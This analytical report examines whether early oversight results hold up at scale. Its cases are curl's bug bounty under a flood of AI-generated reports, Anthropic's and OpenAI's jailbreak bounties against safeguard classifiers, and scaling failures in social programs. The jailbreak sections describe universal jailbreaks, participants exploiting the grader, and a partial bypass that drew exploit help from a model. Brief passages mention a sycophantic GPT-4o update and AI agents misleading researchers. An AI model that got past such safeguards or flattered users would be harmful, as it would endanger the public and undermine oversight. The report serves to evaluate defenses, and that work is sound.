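This method suits a small permanent pool of raters much better than the general public. A company can ask 40 contractors to compare thousands of answers each, but a chatbot may have millions of users who each rate only a few. With so many raters and so few ratings from each, the method would estimate each user's preferences very poorly, and its guarantee would be too weak to be useful.

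The analysis also assumes that the raters represent the people the model will serve, which is doubtful when raters select themselves. A strategyproof method can only remove people's reasons to misstate their preferences, and the users who approved of the sycophantic GPT-4o may have reported theirs honestly.

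## Bug bounties when anyone can submit a report

A maintainer can run a program to see whether a reported flaw is there, whereas a chatbot user's stated preference can't be checked against a correct answer. False bug reports therefore seldom mislead maintainers for long, but they do harm by taking up the time of the people who check them.

### From report to payment

An organization first publishes a scope, which lists the software covered and the kinds of flaws it will pay for. A researcher submits a private report, and the maintainers triage it, which means deciding whether the report is real. If they confirm the flaw, they settle its severity, write a fix, pay the researcher and publish an advisory. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd often handle payments and disputes, as Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018) describe. AI companies use similar programs to find ways around their models'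 safeguards.

Triage can be slow even for experts. Daniel Stenberg, founder and lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, describes the work in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). (A CVE is a public identifier for a known vulnerability.) Someone on curl's seven-member security team usually replied within an hour, but assessing a report took hours to several days and usually involved several people. Most reports did not describe a security problem.

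Triaging a false report takes the maintainers' time but almost none of the sender's. If a confirmed flaw pays $1,000 and a doubtful report has a 1% chance of success, sending it earns $10 on average, which is worthwhile for anyone who values the effort of writing it at less than $10. If each report takes two hours to triage, a hundred of them take the maintainers 200 hours and turn up about one flaw. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, says in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that bounties were meant to reward time and expertise, and that AI tools undermine this by making scanning easy.

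### Invited researchers and open programs

A private program accepts reports only from researchers it has invited, while a public one accepts them from anyone. Public programs had trouble with poor reports long before chatbots. According to Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, 34.5% of reports to public programs on Bugcrowd were invalid, as were 54% of reports to HackerOne before it changed its rules in 2015. They blame this partly on misaligned incentives, because researchers who check their findings carefully use their own time to save the organization time.

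HackerOne's remedy was a reputation score called Signal, which reflects how a researcher's earlier reports turned out. Its *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* explains that a company can set a minimum score for submitting reports. A rate limiter still lets researchers below the minimum submit a limited number.

Reputation also helps determine who gets into private programs. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), five participants said a good reputation brought them private invitations. Nine said researchers without a good reputation are not taken seriously, which makes it hard for beginners to start. Participants in private programs therefore tend to be people who have already succeeded elsewhere. If their reports are better, that is weak evidence of what the same rules would produce with the general public.

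### What happened at curl

curl opened its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. By the time it ended, the program had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, or roughly $1,150 per flaw. For years the confirmed rate, the share of submitted reports that turn out to describe a real vulnerability, was above 15%. In 2025 the number of reports doubled and the rate fell below 5%.

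Stenberg told Computer Weekly that bad reports had once been easy to spot, but the new ones were long, detailed and plausible. Some reporters seemed not to understand their own findings, and pasted his questions into a chatbot to get answers. In one 16-hour period the team received seven reports, none of which identified a vulnerability.

curl stopped paying for bug reports on January 31, 2026. In its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, curl said the bounty had encouraged people to make up problems "in bad faith". But some senders may have believed their software's output. Ross McKerchar, the security chief at Sophos, said that AI agents had sometimes misled even experienced researchers, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

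When curl stopped paying for reports, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and the number of reports fell sharply. But GitHub's system didn't let the team publish rejected reports or hold private internal discussions. On March 1 curl returned to HackerOne, still without offering money, as Stenberg explains in *curl security moves again* (2026).

The reports that followed were much better. By April the share confirmed was back at 15% to 16%, and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

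| Period | Payment | Platform | Volume | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | 3 to 4 reports a week by September | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Much lower | – |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About twice the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |

Later in 2026, Stenberg reported on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that 81 vulnerabilities had been confirmed so far that year. That is nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years, although some of the 81 came from AI scans that the project had agreed to.

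### Why the false reports stopped

The change of platform can't explain the lasting improvement, because the false reports didn't resume after curl returned to HackerOne. The change may explain part of the drop in February, when Stenberg suspected that some senders hadn't yet found the new address.

The end of payment fits the timing better. Bugcrowd, Nextcloud and Google were still offering money in 2026, and all three complained of mostly poor reports during months when curl received few. But curl had paid for reports from 2019 to 2024 without such trouble, and the paid programs of Ruby, Node.js and Rails saw no comparable surge in 2025, so money alone doesn't cause a surge of false reports. Node.js has since introduced a minimum Signal score for reporters, which suggests it had some trouble too.

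Better AI tools can also explain why the number of good reports rose, which removing a reward can't. Stenberg asked other open-source developers on the social network Mastodon whether they saw the same trend, and people from 27 other projects, including Ruby, Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they did. The poll was informal, and developers who had seen the trend were more likely to answer. Still, curl's decision about its own bounty is unlikely to have caused a change in so many other projects.

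The most plausible explanation is that better tools produced the good reports, while the lack of payment helped keep the bad ones away. curl changed its payment and its platform on the same day, just as the tools were improving, so we can't tell from its record how much each contributed. Restoring the bounty for a few months would be informative, but the team has little reason to take the risk.

Researchers also want public credit, so ending payment did not remove every reward. One reporter appealed when curl declined to assign a CVE to a bug that could cause harm only under very unlikely conditions. Stenberg writes on daniel.haxx.se that MITRE, which decides such disputes, asked curl for its reasons three times between February and June 2026 before ruling in curl's favor.

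### What a confirmed flaw costs

The average triage time needed to find one real flaw is the time spent per report divided by the share of reports that are real. At two hours per report, that is about 13 hours if 15% of reports are real and 40 hours if 5% are. At 5%, the triage for each real flaw cost curl more than its average bounty of about $1,150 if a maintainer's time was worth more than $29 an hour.

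By this measure curl had recovered by April 2026. But the maintainers' workload depends on how many reports arrive, and every real flaw also needs a fix and an advisory. If *N* reports arrive each week and a confirmed flaw takes another *f* hours, the weekly work is

*N*(*t* + *cf*)

The following example uses curl's approximate volumes and assumes two hours of triage per report and ten more hours per confirmed flaw:

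| | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 3.5 | 7 |
| Confirmed rate | 5% | 15% |
| Weekly triage | 7 hours | 14 hours |
| Weekly work on confirmed flaws | 1.75 hours | 10.5 hours |
| Total weekly work | 8.75 hours | 24.5 hours |
| Total work per confirmed flaw | 50 hours | 23 hours |

Each confirmed flaw takes less than half as much work as before, but the team's total work nearly triples because triage doubles and the better reports reveal more real flaws to fix.

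The example unrealistically assumes that every report takes equally long to check. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), a theoretical model of rules against spam, makes the same assumption but acknowledges that dismissing an obviously worthless report takes less work than verifying a real finding. Because of this assumption, the example understates how much the load grew as report quality improved. The example also leaves out ordinary bugs without security consequences, which made up about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports earlier in 2026.

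In *The pressure* (May 2026), Stenberg wrote that he spent almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had become concerned about his working hours. The project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so its maintainers could rest, and Stenberg delayed the next release by two weeks.

The team came under pressure again in the fall. In his weekly email of October 24, 2026, Stenberg described several days with about ten new reports each. At that pace, a full week of reports would take 245 hours of work under the assumptions above, or 35 hours for each member of a seven-person team. In his December 5 email, he reported that 19 confirmed vulnerabilities were awaiting publication and that the team had put off a new batch of 25 findings until after the next release.

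That batch came from a sender that curl had invited. In October the project enrolled in OSS-Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic searches important open-source software for flaws. The first delivery, on November 5, contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports how the team classified them:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
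| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Only 11% of Anthropic's findings were confirmed as vulnerabilities, partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity one. But 41 of the 45 findings pointed to something worth fixing, and eleven of those were still waiting two weeks later. Only one report was completely wrong, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. Anthropic was cooperative and its reports were mostly accurate, but Stenberg still wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if future findings were equally trivial.

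curl can't safely ignore such reports, however. In September an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had found one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. Under rare conditions, it could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The team confirmed the report within hours and shortened its release cycle by two weeks to deliver the fix. Had the researcher found the flaw during the July break, the report would have had to wait until August.

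### Other programs in 2026

Several other programs stopped paying in 2026, for two different reasons. The Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund that had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, paused in March. It had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them. HackerOne said AI-assisted research was changing the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. This was similar to curl's problem after March, when there were more real flaws than the available people could fix.

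The pause also halted the bounty at Node.js, which had relied on the fund since 2016 and had no budget of its own. Node.js's *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* states that the project still accepts reports. Its volunteers still had to triage them but could no longer pay researchers for good ones.

Elsewhere, the problem was low-quality reports. Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or low-quality, according to Computing. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports" and hoped to restart it with better filters.

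Google has far more staff than curl or Nextcloud, but on October 1 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source program. The program had offered between $100 and $31,337 per flaw, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". The program still accepts reports about the supply chain, the systems used to build and distribute software, and Google's other bounties continue. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, adds that Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

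Figures for a whole platform look less alarming. HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, and about a quarter were valid and exploitable, according to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne*. That implies about 26,700 submissions in March 2025 and 11,700 valid ones in March 2026, so the number of valid reports grew unless more than 44% were valid a year earlier. HackerOne sells triage services and has an interest in showing that bounties still work, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a general collapse in quality.

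They also fit HackerOne's view that curl is unusual. Michiel Prins, a HackerOne co-founder, told Computer Weekly that most of the company's customers pay for managed triage, so their own staff see only the serious findings. Open-source projects often have small teams and nobody to sort reports first. A surge in reports that a large company can handle by buying more triage may overwhelm a volunteer project, even if the mix of reports is the same.

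### Ways to reduce the load

Many programs now ask senders to do more of the checking. GitHub requires a working demonstration of the harm a flaw could cause. It closes reports on excluded topics, which can lower the sender's reputation, and gives branded merchandise instead of cash for valid findings with little security impact. These rules should discourage people from submitting whatever a scanner produces.

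A demonstration proves that a flaw exists, but maintainers still have to judge whether it matters. The OSS-Scanner findings came with demonstrations, yet 80% of the findings were ordinary bugs. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that producing a demonstration used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "just a prompt or two". Requiring proof is therefore a good defense against invented flaws, but it does little to protect maintainers from large numbers of reports about real but trivial ones.

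Reputation requirements are harder to evade than bans, because a banned person can open a new account, but it will have no record of good reports. The requirements also exclude some newcomers who would send useful reports. Stenberg says most reports to curl come from people who have never reported to the project before. HackerOne's rule is a reasonable compromise, since it lets newcomers submit a few reports and earn the right to submit more. But it may have little effect on careless senders, because the bug hunters in the 2023 study rated reputation systems the second least important feature of a bounty platform.

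According to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, whether such barriers are worthwhile depends on how heavy the triage burden already is. In the paper's model, rules against spam can cost a company money by discouraging useful research. But the model contains no low-quality reports, so it leaves out the main benefit of the rules and can't show whether a program flooded with false reports should adopt them.

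Of these measures, only submission limits cap maintainers' workload regardless of report quality. After a steep rise in AI-assisted proposals for code changes, curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals at a time. A similar cap on vulnerability reports would protect maintainers, but a researcher with several serious findings would have to delay reporting some while users remained exposed.

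A deposit would make senders pay for being wrong. Suppose a sender forfeits a deposit *D* if the maintainers reject the report and receives a bounty *B* if they confirm it. Ignoring the effort of writing the report, submitting it is worthwhile only if the chance of success *q* satisfies

*qB* > (1 − *q*)*D*, or *q* > *D*/(*B* + *D*)

With curl's former average bounty of $1,150 and a $50 deposit, the break-even success rate is about 4%. Someone whose reports have a 1% chance of success would lose an average of $38 per report, while someone with a 15% chance would gain an average of $130.

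The calculation assumes that senders know their chances and trust the organization to judge fairly. An organization that keeps the deposits would profit from rejecting reports, and a beginner may be unable to risk $50 on a stranger's decision. Researchers suggested charging senders for triage long ago, but programs have avoided it because it would drive many senders away. At a project like curl, which pays no bounty, even a small deposit would require honest senders to risk money with no chance of earning any.

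Since October 26, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg expects each report to take as much work as before but hopes that more people will share it. Attackers also learn of these flaws before users have the fix, a drawback curl accepts for less severe flaws. Over 90% of its submissions in recent years could quickly be classed below high severity.

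Paying for repairs addresses the shortage more directly. Google now points researchers to a program that rewards security improvements to its open-source projects. But maintainers must also review outsiders' patches. Most of the OSS-Scanner findings that came with a proposed patch still needed human work on the fix, so paying per patch could replace a backlog of reports with a backlog of patches. Paying maintainers would add people who can work through either backlog. Stenberg has asked companies that depend on curl to fund more developers, but he does not expect much to change.

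## Invited and public challenges to AI safeguards

AI companies also run bounties for the safeguards on their models, paying participants to act as adversaries and try to make a language model answer questions it should refuse. How much such a test reveals depends on how many people take part, how the company chooses them and how long they keep trying.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every question in a field, such as chemical weapons. Companies worry about this kind most, because someone without training would need answers to many questions to do serious harm. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that monitor a conversation and block dangerous content. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from written rules about what to allow.

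### The invited bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first large test. Eight hundred people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 of them based on their available time, experience and ethical judgment. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), but this estimate relies partly on participants' own reports, which may be too high.

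Participants had to find one method that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An AI grader compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards and accepted those that scored at least half as high. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the method worked on, and allowed one retry for most of the program.

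None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six by the half-score standard. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports combined.

Participants who submitted the most successful reports had mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the safeguards were stronger than the scores suggest. But some of the participants' effort therefore went into beating the grader, which determined the payments, and did little to test the classifiers. Another report appeared to contain answers to every question, but Anthropic traced this to an error in how it had installed the classifiers. Anthropic did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, though a real attacker could have exploited the same error.

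Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, objected that a method that works on only some of the questions still reveals a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues answer that complex projects have many steps. If a project has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a usable answer for each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. That supports treating universal jailbreaks as the worst case, but the calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't fill the gaps from other sources.

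### The public week

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak an eight-level demo, with one question about chemical weapons at each level. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days.

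Anthropic judged that one of the four used a universal method and another was a borderline case. The remaining two used several separate methods, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

| | Invited bounty | Public week |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
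| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One retry after grading | Automatic grading during the challenge |
| Rewards | Up to $15,000, with payment for partial success | $10,000 and $20,000 for the first to pass every level, announced on the third day |
| System | A prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | A newer version that refused far less |

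The public group succeeded with no more total effort than the invited group. Time alone therefore can't explain the difference, but the system's strictness might. A model that refuses almost half of ordinary requests is hard to jailbreak, but it is also hard to sell. Anthropic's improved classifiers for chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, which left attackers much more room to find prompts that worked.

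Anthropic points out that the demo was easier to beat than a real product in two ways. The automatic grader showed participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses. However, a real attacker wouldn't be limited to seven days.

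### How often a small group finds nothing

Suppose each participant has the same chance *q* of finding a universal method, independently of the others. One participant fails with probability 1 − *q*, and all *N* fail with probability (1 − *q*)ᴺ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

One success among 339 participants suggests that *q* is about 1/339. At that rate, a group of 183 has a 58% chance of finding no universal method, so the invited result would be unsurprising even if the two systems had been equally strong. A repeat of the public week would also find none 37% of the time, and Anthropic would need about 1,000 participants for a 95% chance of at least one success.

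An invited round that finds nothing is weak evidence about what a public round will find. If *q* were 1.6%, the formula gives a group of 183 a 5% chance of finding nothing. By the usual statistical standard, the invited result is therefore compatible with a weakness that five or six people in a group of 339 would find on average.

The 58% figure is rough because it is based on a single success. The number of participants is also uncertain, because the 339 people in Anthropic's chart are those who passed the first level, and others may have tried and failed. If 1,000 had tried, *q* would be 1/1,000, and a group of 183 would find nothing 83% of the time.

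The formula also leaves out differences in skill, which matter because companies select participants. If they drew participants at random from all potential attackers, the result would depend only on the attackers' average chance of success. Suppose 1% of potential attackers are experts who each have a 30% chance of success, and everyone else has no chance. A random group of 183 would find a method about 42% of the time. If selection raised the share of experts to 10%, the chance would exceed 99%, and if it excluded all experts, the chance would be zero.

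*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a later test. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for one version of the system in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Even a large number of attempts can therefore miss jailbreaks if the people able to find them don't take part.

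Participants may also share what they learn, so their chances of success may not be independent. All four successes in the public week came in the last two days. Sharing could explain this, but so could the prizes announced on the third day or the time needed to work through eight levels. Sharing matters more after a product's release, because once somebody publishes a working method, people who could never have found it themselves can use it.

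### Newer classifiers and longer tests

Anthropic kept running bounties as it improved the system. Cunningham and colleagues call a method a high-risk finding if it answers at least six of eight questions with at least half the unguarded model's score. They compare four versions:

| Version | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 100,000 attempts | Methods that answered all eight questions |
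|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks of questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One check of the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A cheap check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The same, with a first check based on the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first row covers the same basic design that survived the invited bounty, but in a version that refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic. In longer testing of that version, participants found four methods that got it to answer every question. This suggests that bounty participants can find universal jailbreaks without a public contest if a company gives them enough time and a system that is practical to use.

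Anthropic says the newest version has the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach it has tested, but one finding is too few to establish an improvement. If the newest version were exactly as vulnerable as the two before it, 198,000 attempts would produce one finding or none about 48% of the time. Even at the older design's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, since one person may make thousands with variations on a single idea.

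Rule changes make the newest result somewhat more impressive. For the last two versions, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made success easier. It also replaced four of the eight questions, and the versions protected different models, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

The tests also give a rough idea of how long manipulation takes. The four complete methods against the older design took an average of 27 hours each, by the finders' own estimates, and the one against the second version took 100. But these figures include only the time of people who succeeded. The single high-risk finding against the newest version took its finder 30 hours, while all participants together spent about 1,736. An attacker who doesn't know in advance which approach will work should expect to spend closer to the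 combined total.

Some people may join a bounty for free access to the model, and counting their ordinary use would inflate the number of attempts and make the safeguards look stronger. Cunningham and colleagues therefore counted attempts only from users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. Anthropic also stopped giving participants general-purpose credits, partly to prevent misuse.

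### Who may take part

Anthropic said the week of public testing had given it valuable information for improving its classifiers. HackerOne, which sells access to outside testers, also recommends using such testers alongside other methods. Yet most of the programs that followed were closed to the public. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers it had not yet released (Anthropic, 2025). It made the program invite-only so that it could respond promptly to submissions. A successor program for Claude Opus 4 was also invite-only, but Anthropic began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on public forums.

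In *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI invited people with relevant experience to look for one prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) lists $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first team to get all ten questions answered with several prompts. OpenAI thus offered money for a less general success, as Anthropic's first public prize had.

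For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge to five questions and placed all prompts, answers and findings under a nondisclosure agreement. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. A higher reward should attract more skilled people and keep them working longer. Secrecy keeps a working method from spreading, but it also stops participants from sharing ideas the way attackers can, and it means outsiders must rely on OpenAI for the results.

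### What happened after a quiet bounty

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Before the launch, outside participants had spent more than 1,000 hours on a bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek. A public claim of a jailbreak followed soon after the release, and Anthropic disputed it.

A second report had much larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit one of them. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic restored the general public's access to Fable 5 on July 1.

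Anthropic considered the bypass minor because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. It had an interest in calling the bypass minor, but it named the models it had tested, and the government lifted the controls. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often.

The bounty's result still held at the end of June, since nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by then. But the bounty had tested a narrower question than the one the government acted on. Willison's objection to the 2025 tests applies here too, because a partial jailbreak was enough to take the model offline for almost three weeks.

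Anthropic has since said that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it aims to find the major ones first with its partners. It opened a HackerOne program for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in the released model. It also drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 so that companies and governments can agree on which jailbreaks need an urgent response. Anthropic would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on the last criterion, and one that is already public gets the full score.

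## How often results from cooperative groups have failed to carry over

Anthropic's invited testers found no universal jailbreak in two months, but participants in a public contest found one within a week. Estimating how often early results fail this way requires many such pairs of tests, all judged by the same rule.

*Impossible by Conventional Means* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2020) comes close to counting such failures for a related kind of project. It lists ten open challenges from 2009 to 2018, in which organizers asked the public to help with tasks such as finding hidden objects or piecing together shredded documents, and gives one unexpected lesson from each. Four of the lessons involved misinformation or sabotage. But at least two of those four challenges still reached their goal, so the presence of saboteurs is a poor measure of failure.

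### Eleven matched pairs

The table below covers the mechanisms in the earlier sections, using stricter criteria. A pair of results qualifies if real people or AI models took part in both cases, both results bear on the same question, and the second group was larger, joined differently or had more to gain than the first. "Held" means the later result supports the same conclusion as the first, "weakened" means it does so only under extra conditions, and "failed" means it supports the opposite conclusion.

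This rule excludes simulations, such as the one in which 12% of raters broke the core Community Notes algorithm, because they show what an attack could do rather than what happened. It also excludes the bounty for Claude Fable 5, because the public had that model for only three days before Anthropic suspended it, and it came back with different safeguards.

| Measure | Test group and result | Later group and result | Verdict | What changed |
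|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate's lead over consultancy | Practiced students: 10 points | Online recruits: 9 points | Held | How people joined |
| Judges' accuracy as AI debaters improve | Debaters that chose among drafts: rose | Debaters trained to win: fairly stable with short critiques, worse with long ones | Weakened | What debaters gained |
| Match between crowd and fact-checkers on news sites | Raters told nothing about Facebook: 0.868 | Raters told Facebook would get the results: 0.877 | Held | What people gained |
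| Accuracy of crowd fact-checks | Paid crowd: matched professionals | Community Notes volunteers: 97% of 205 COVID-19 notes accurate | Held | How people joined |
| Share of items that got a decision | Paid crowd with assigned headlines: all | Community Notes volunteers: about 12% of notes | Failed | How people joined |
| Effect of a displayed note | US pilot: 25% to 34% less liking and retweeting | Worldwide program: nearly half fewer later reposts | Held | Number of people |
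| Preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 | Screened contractors: preferred it | Unscreened contractors: preferred it about as often | Held | How people joined |
| Approval of a GPT-4o update | Small user trial: positive | General release: withdrawn within days | Failed | None; training had already used such ratings |
| Confirmed rate at curl | Reporters before 2025: above 15% | Reporters in 2025: below 5% | Failed | What people gained, as reports took less effort |
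| Universal jailbreaks, early 2025 | 183 invited testers: none | 339 public participants: at least one | Failed | Number of people, and the classifiers |
| Universal jailbreaks, later version | Bounty participants: none in 569,000 attempts | Outside experts: some | Failed | How people joined |

Five of the eleven results carried over, one weakened and five failed. Several verdicts are debatable. Debate's nine-point lead among online recruits could be due to chance. The recruits also read arguments written by AI models, whereas the students had argued against each other. The verdict on Community Notes depends on whether one counts all notes or only those displayed.

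In three of the five pairs where the result carried over, researchers or a company had also recruited the second group. The other two pairs cover notes that had mostly already passed the rating process, so they don't measure what was lost in that process. Among the open mechanisms, only curl's did well across all submissions, and that was in 2026, after the project had stopped paying for reports.

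Both jailbreak results failed to carry over, which is less surprising than it looks. One newcomer can refute a finding that nobody in the group could produce a universal jailbreak, whereas a few unusual newcomers will barely change a finding that a crowd agrees with experts, because that finding is about an average.

### Social programs that shrank

Economists have better data on scaling because governments and companies have repeated some programs many times and recorded every result. Participants rarely try to defeat these programs, so the figures show how much a result can shrink when no one is working against the program.

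The largest comparison concerns nudges, which are small interventions such as reminders and simplified letters. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials published in academic journals with 126 trials involving 23 million people, run by two American government teams. The published nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the government teams' nudges.

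Most of this gap probably existed before anything was scaled up. According to the working paper *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), the typical published trial had 484 people in each treatment group and could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. In such a trial, an estimate has to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, the result will be significant only when chance makes the estimate at least three times too large. The paper estimates that researchers write up and publish trials without significant results only about a tenth as often as trials with them.

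In the 2022 version, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. For example, published trials used more face-to-face contact, while government teams relied on letters and emails. An oversight mechanism that does worse after its first test may therefore have been weaker from the start than that test suggested.

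Early results can mislead even when researchers publish every trial. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) studied 111 randomized trials that the company Opower ran with 8.6 million households. Opower mailed reports comparing households' energy use with their neighbors'. The reports cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites and by 1.26% at the next 101.

The first ten sites covered half a million households across the country, but they were not representative of the later ones. Utilities in environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the program early, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also began with their heaviest users, who had the most to save. When Allcott used the detailed data from the early sites to predict the later average, the predictions were 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high. One statistical adjustment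 for differences between households made the forecast worse, because it raised the prediction for homes with electric heating but didn't account for other ways the later sites differed.

Oversight experiments probably have the same bias. A university with a debate team is more likely to run a debate experiment, and its students are more likely to be good at debating. In Allcott's medical example, trials of an operation on the neck artery admitted only experienced surgeons whose patients had low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials, but patients died more often at hospitals that had not taken part than at those that had.

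Scaling up a program can also create opposition that a small trial would never meet. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) randomly assigned 128 schools to receive an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract and 64 to a control group. The charity World Vision managed the program in half of the 128 schools, and the government managed it in the rest. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations under the charity, while the effect under the government was indistinguishable from zero.

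The contracts were identical, and differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. But during the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them, which made the link between performance and keeping the job less believable. The government also paid salaries later, and scores improved less where the delays were longer. Bold and colleagues call these explanations tentative. Still, their trial separates the effect of the program from the effect of the organization running it, which few comparisons of oversight mechanisms can do.

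### Mechanisms that met opponents

Machine-learning security has the worst record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) urged researchers to test every defense against attackers who know how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) still defeated all thirteen published defenses that it re-tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks succeeded 90% of the time in two defended setups where a fixed attack had succeeded 15% and 28% of the time. The 2020 result is unusually informative because the researchers reported on every defense they had initially selected, so they did not leave out any that survived. But they did not choose the thirteen at random, so the result doesn't mean that every defense fails.

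Prediction markets have done better. Traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so a share's price estimates the event's probability. If a manipulator pushes the price too high, other traders can profit by betting against it, which should push it back down. In laboratory markets that Hanson, Oprea and Porter described in 2006, some traders had a reason to distort the price, but the others allowed for it and prices stayed accurate.

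Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested the same idea on Manifold, a public website where traders could donate their winnings to charity. They randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. They raised the price by five percentage points in the first group, lowered it by five in the second, and left the third alone. If other traders had fully corrected these changes, the ten-point gap between the first two groups would have disappeared.

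| Time after the trades | Gap between the groups | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | About 10 points | – |
| One week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
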